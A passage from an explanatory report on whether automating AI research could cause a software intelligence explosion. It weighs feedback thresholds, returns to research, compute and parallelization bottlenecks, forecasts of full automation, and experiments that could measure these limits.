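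| 2 times | 75 hours | 1.33 times | 33% | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 60 hours | 1.67 times | 17% | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 55 hours | 1.82 times | 9% | 0.3 |

At first the feedback is above the threshold, so research on the first process accelerates. This acceleration ends when the process is twice as fast, because the feedback has then fallen to 1. At that point, training as a whole is only a third faster. Overall progress stops accelerating even earlier, because each further gain in the first process affects a smaller part of the total. Only progress on the second process can make research accelerate again.

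A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Agents are probably most helpful where results take little compute to check, such as in making trained models run faster, and least helpful where a test needs a large training run, as with new architectures. Early gains from agents could therefore be concentrated in the parts of the system that reach their limits first.

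Acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. The loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. AI could get better at these faster and faster while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. Research agents are already somewhat uneven in this way, as they have beaten people on tasks with a clear metric but failed to write good papers.

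### If AI could do all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster. It assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research as well as the best people, and that the number of chips then stays fixed.

Under this assumption, if software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. In the earlier notation, *q* × *s* is 1, and the condition depends only on the return to research. Forethought calls this return *r* and defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

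A simple example shows why the threshold is 1. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the third takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps growing at the same rate, the third takes just over a month. The doubling times then shrink so quickly that they add up to only eight months, after which the model breaks down.

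If the first doubling takes a month, the outcome depends on *r* as follows:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth in software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | About 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 45-fold |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 times | No limit in the model after about 3.4 months |

Software would improve enormously even at an *r* of 0.5, because the first doubling would take only a month. In practice, physical limits would end any explosion, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

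Forethought estimates *r* from the history of several kinds of software. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning from trial and error and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image-recognition estimate, which Forethought considers the most relevant, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the figures to a range of roughly 1 to 4 to allow for new abilities and better ways of using trained models. They then halve this range to 0.5–2, because compute grew throughout the historical period but would be fixed in the scenario they consider. They conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely".

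The final range includes values above and below 1, and its position depends largely on two rough guesses, which are to double the estimate for new abilities and halve it for fixed compute. The image-recognition study also measured effort by the number of researchers and looked at the compute needed to train models, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

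The speedrun provides some evidence for a high return. METR found that each successful contribution since January 2025 took about the same human effort and produced about the same percentage gain. If that is right, improvements weren't getting harder to find, so *b* would be close to zero and the return very large. But the effort estimates come from two interviews and a language model's guesses, and contributors may have needed less time because their AI tools were improving.

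Some evidence also counts against treating extra copies of an AI as extra researchers. METR's agents stopped improving the speedrun code after a few thousand dollars, so running more of them would have added little. This shows that the assumption doesn't hold for the agents METR tested, but it doesn't refute Forethought's argument, which is about future systems that match people at everything. Even with better systems, a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also disputes the assumption that research can be divided among any number of workers.

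Another obstacle is that the largest models take months to train. Forethought replies that better algorithms can shorten training as well as improve the model. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could allow a training run one-third as long with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then probably delay an explosion without preventing one, provided that algorithms improve fast enough to both shorten training and improve the model.

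### Forecasts of full automation

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, meaning that a leading model could train its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

Clark bases this mostly on how quickly AI has improved at the separate tasks that make up AI research:

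| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |

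Agents can also manage other agents, which lets them take on larger projects. Like Anthropic, Clark argues that AI could automate most AI research without radical new ideas. He gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks progress still needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. On one of the more realistic tests, turning a raw language model into a useful assistant, agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that people at AI companies had made.

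Evidence since May on AI creativity is mixed. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which the Lean community verified, is hard to dismiss as routine, though Clark had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closer to what he forecasts, and the agents it tested fell far short of the human method. Clark also has a stake in the subject. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Anthropic's public warnings about self-improving AI as partly a "positioning play".

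Clark's forecast is about whether AI can do the work, and it doesn't specify the cost or how much better the successor has to be. A model could train its successor while the feedback remained below the threshold, and each round would then bring a smaller improvement unless people added more compute. Forecasters have given lower odds for a large increase in speed. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before the agents of 2026 and might give higher odds now.

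## Limits set by experiment compute and by running research in parallel

An agent can propose an experiment for a few cents, but the chips that run it also cost money. In SkyPilot's search, the agent accounted for only 3% of the bill. If a company adds agents without adding chips, the extra proposals wait in a queue.

Companies are buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But an acceleration driven by software alone would have to happen with roughly the chips that exist at the time. Its speed would depend on how much faster research goes when the supply of researchers grows enormously and experiment compute doesn't.

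### How much compute goes to experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The other 90% went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company knows how that 90% was divided among these uses.

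Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave figures of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models cost about $500 million, or 10% of that total. If the research cost was spread over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

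Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

The figures measure how much compute research uses, which may be more than it needs. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to test how well its researchers could work with a tenth as many.

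### A ceiling on the speed-up

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard one to AI research:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (people and AI together) and *Y* is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. The two halves give compute and labour equal weight, which is an assumption. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other.

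If compute stays at 1 while labour (*L*) grows without limit and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and the rate of progress (*Y*) approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this limit is (½)^(−5) = 32, so adding researchers could never make progress more than 32 times as fast.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
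| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The entries give the pace of progress as a multiple of the starting pace. The first column applies Amdahl's law to a process in which labour and compute each take half the time. In the third column, the pace is still well below its ceiling after a 1,000-fold increase in labour, so a company could get a large acceleration before it noticed the ceiling.

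The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so doubling the number of chips raises it to 64 for a ρ of −0.2. This ceiling on the pace of progress also applies only at today's level of difficulty. If improvements get harder to find, progress slows down even with unlimited researchers.

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. One widely cited study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of −0.4. But a factory's need for machines may be a poor guide to an AI company's need for experiments.

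### An attempt to measure it at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher if compute can replace researchers, and only a little more if it can't.

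The size of this response is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1, the inputs can replace each other and there is no ceiling. Below 1, there is one. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways:

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | Researchers can replace compute fairly easily |
| Experiments close in size to the company's largest models | −0.10 | More researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments |

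An elasticity of 2.58 means that when compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company buys about six times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers can't replace each other at all.

The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. The biggest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies moved their spending from staff towards compute. Spending a larger share on something that is getting cheaper suggests that it's replacing something else, whereas spending a larger share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that companies can't do without it.

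There is a statistical reason to doubt the first version: if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. The second version has worse data, though. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run is the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate is for an input that never varies in the data.

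The assumed ratio also looks far too low. Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from the estimated compute of known models, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. This error would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant over time, but there is little reason to expect it did. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

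In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, which spending data can't show.

### Reasons the ceiling may be higher

Forethought thinks that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Most estimates from other industries come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a 1,000-fold increase in AI labour means extrapolating far beyond the range where anyone has tested the formula. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, presumably because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. The studies also measure only the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too.

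A more direct objection is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so neither input stays fixed during a software-driven acceleration. One reply is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and since those models grow too, the number of such experiments doesn't rise.

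Forethought answers that the number of experiments at the scale of the largest training runs has fallen over the past decade, because those runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. Yet algorithms kept improving, when progress should have slowed if it depended on large experiments. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck. It's weaker evidence about a future with fixed compute, because companies were adding researchers and chips throughout that decade, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

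Compute per researcher has grown many times over without researchers becoming so scarce that additional chips were useless, which is another reason to doubt a strongly negative ρ. But this evidence comes from adding compute to scarce labour, whereas automation would add labour to scarce compute.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop bad ones early. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that better judgement yields more progress per unit of experiment compute. When they put their estimate of how quickly judgement improves into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone makes research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The estimate comes from tasks with 40 hours on one chip, so using it in the forecast assumes that the same trend holds for much larger experiments.

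If 3% of a loop's experiments are hits, choosing experiments perfectly would make every one a hit, so better selection can raise the hit rate at most 33-fold. Further gains would require larger hits or smaller experiments. No research system has shown a 33-fold gain, so this limit is still a long way off.

Forethought's remaining argument is partly intuition. It rejects the lower values of ρ because they imply a ceiling below 10, which it considers implausible given what unlimited researchers could do with today's chips. It also suggests that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table the gap is already threefold at 1,000 times the labour. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

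A ceiling matters less if compute can grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The narrower question of what happens when compute is fixed remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which presents an economic model, leaves the possibility of an experiment bottleneck to future research.

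### Gains that small experiments miss

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results also hold at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models' training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of that period and measured how much compute each saved.

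Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none, not the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate savings. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about a third less than expected.

The researchers then compared designs at several sizes. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time, and the newer one was the Transformer. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives these contributions:

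| Source of the gain | Efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| All the other innovations included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. This is a problem for a loop that tests only small models. Such a loop would have kept the Transformer, which was clearly better even in small experiments, but would have badly underestimated its value.

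The change in how to divide compute is the more worrying case. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The rule was wrong, partly because they derived it from small models. The correct rule, published in 2022, gives nearly the same answer within the range they tested and differs only for larger models. A search confined to small models would have found almost no reason to replace the old rule.

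*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and confirm.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated very far from their experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023, so a small error in the trend would change the 352-fold figure a lot. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM, since few people have studied how to scale it. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the experiments didn't cover better training data or anything after 2023.

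A loop can reduce the problem by testing each change at two or more model sizes and recording how the gain changes. Suppose one change makes training 1.30 times as fast on both a small model and a larger one that takes ten times the compute to train. Another makes training 1.05 times as fast on the small model and 1.15 times as fast on the larger one. The first change ranks higher on both models. But if the trends continue, the second will make training about 1.5 times as fast on a model that takes 10,000 times the compute of the small one, compared with 1.30 times for the first. Telling 1.05 from 1.15 takes many repeated runs, however, and each run on the larger model takes ten times the compute.

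### Why research can't be split without limit

Unlimited chips wouldn't remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A second copy of a factory doubles a company's output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first, because a discovery is useful everywhere once anyone has made it. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

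Each part of this can fail, and duplication is the easiest failure to quantify. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 500 promising ideas at random, they test only about 432 different ideas on average. Doubling the number of agents adds about 59 more. A coordinator with a list could cover all 500 with 500 agents, but someone has to write the list, and agents running on the same model tend to think of the same ideas, as they did in the weak-to-strong project.

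The time a search takes also depends on whether its experiments run in parallel or in sequence. A thousand five-minute runs use 83 GPU-hours and cost $250 either way, but they take five minutes on 1,000 chips and three and a half days on one.

To compare the gains, suppose that the effects of changes follow a bell curve, with an average of 2 units of harm and a standard deviation of 1 unit. About 2.3% of changes then help. Suppose also that scores contain no noise and that good ideas don't run out:

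| Arrangement | Time | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at once, keeping the best | 5 minutes | 1.2 units |
| 10 rounds of 100, keeping the best each time | 50 minutes | 5.2 units |
| 1,000 in sequence, keeping every improvement | 83 hours | 8.5 units |

The parallel search found about 23 helpful changes, as many as the sequence did, but used only one of them. Merging them all would take one more five-minute run. If a third of the gain disappeared, as in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the merged version would gain 5.7 units. That is two thirds of the sequence's gain in a five-hundredth of the time, so running in parallel works very well for independent changes like these.

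Running experiments in parallel works much less well when each one depends on the result of the last. An agent that learns from run 10 that the model needs more training steps can work on that problem in run 11, but it couldn't if it had started 1,000 runs at once. Training is also sequential, because each adjustment to a model starts from the previous one. Trammell calls this serial depth. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but beyond some point only faster chips or better methods make a single experiment finish sooner. If a discovery takes ten experiments in a row and each lasts a month, it takes ten months however many agents the company has.

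Trammell adds an input to the usual economic models, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, or a simulator accurate enough to replace a slow test. The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. Standard models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

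If coordination improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology under study improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising. We can't determine from past data which case applies, because human researchers have probably never been numerous enough for this limit to matter much.

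Agents have some advantages over people when research runs in parallel. They can start with identical knowledge and share logs and code instantly, so replacing people with agents could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Companies might also train agents to think in more varied ways. Existing evidence covers only small groups. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, splitting the same number of trials among ten identical agents did no visible harm, but this is weak evidence about the effect of using ten thousand.

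### Experiments that could measure the limits

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments on research itself. One of their proposals is to give teams different compute budgets at random and see how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. The main proposals, with Trammell's added, would settle different things:

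| Experiment | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Give teams random amounts of compute and labour | Teams with little compute do nearly as well if they have enough labour, so the ceiling is high or absent | Extra labour stops helping, so the ceiling is close |
| Test discoveries from small models on much larger ones | Most still help, so small experiments can replace large ones | Many fail, so large experiments are the scarce input |
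| Separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms | Algorithms explain most progress, which suits research loops | Data explains most of it, so better algorithms alone would bring less |
| Give the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time | Progress keeps rising with the size of the group | Progress levels off, which shows how many agents can work together usefully |

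The first experiment would need very large differences in labour to distinguish between values of ρ. Doubling labour makes research between 1.33 and 1.41 times as fast for every value in the earlier table, and no realistic trial could detect such a small difference. A hundredfold increase makes research between 2 and 10 times as fast, depending on ρ. Companies can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but they can run a hundred times as many agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. This has the same weakness as a trial that doubles labour, since a manager's guess is unlikely to be accurate to within a few per cent.

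If the third experiment found that data matters most, agents might still help by filtering or generating it. They would need a loop that lets them change the data, which Karpathy's public loop does not allow.

Trammell proposes the nanoGPT speedrun as the problem for the fourth experiment. Every group would have to start from the same record, because otherwise a slowdown could mean that the remaining improvements were harder to find. The design would also have to fix how many chips each agent gets. The experiment would measure how well labour replaces compute if every group had the same number of chips, and how well research can be divided among agents if each agent had its own.

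At the speedrun's current record, one training run takes 1.43 minutes on eight chips and costs about 57 cents. Testing groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 50 runs per agent, would therefore cost about $32,000 in training compute, plus the cost of the agents. An outside research group could afford this experiment, but testing whether discoveries transfer to the largest models requires training a model of that size, which only a few companies can pay for.
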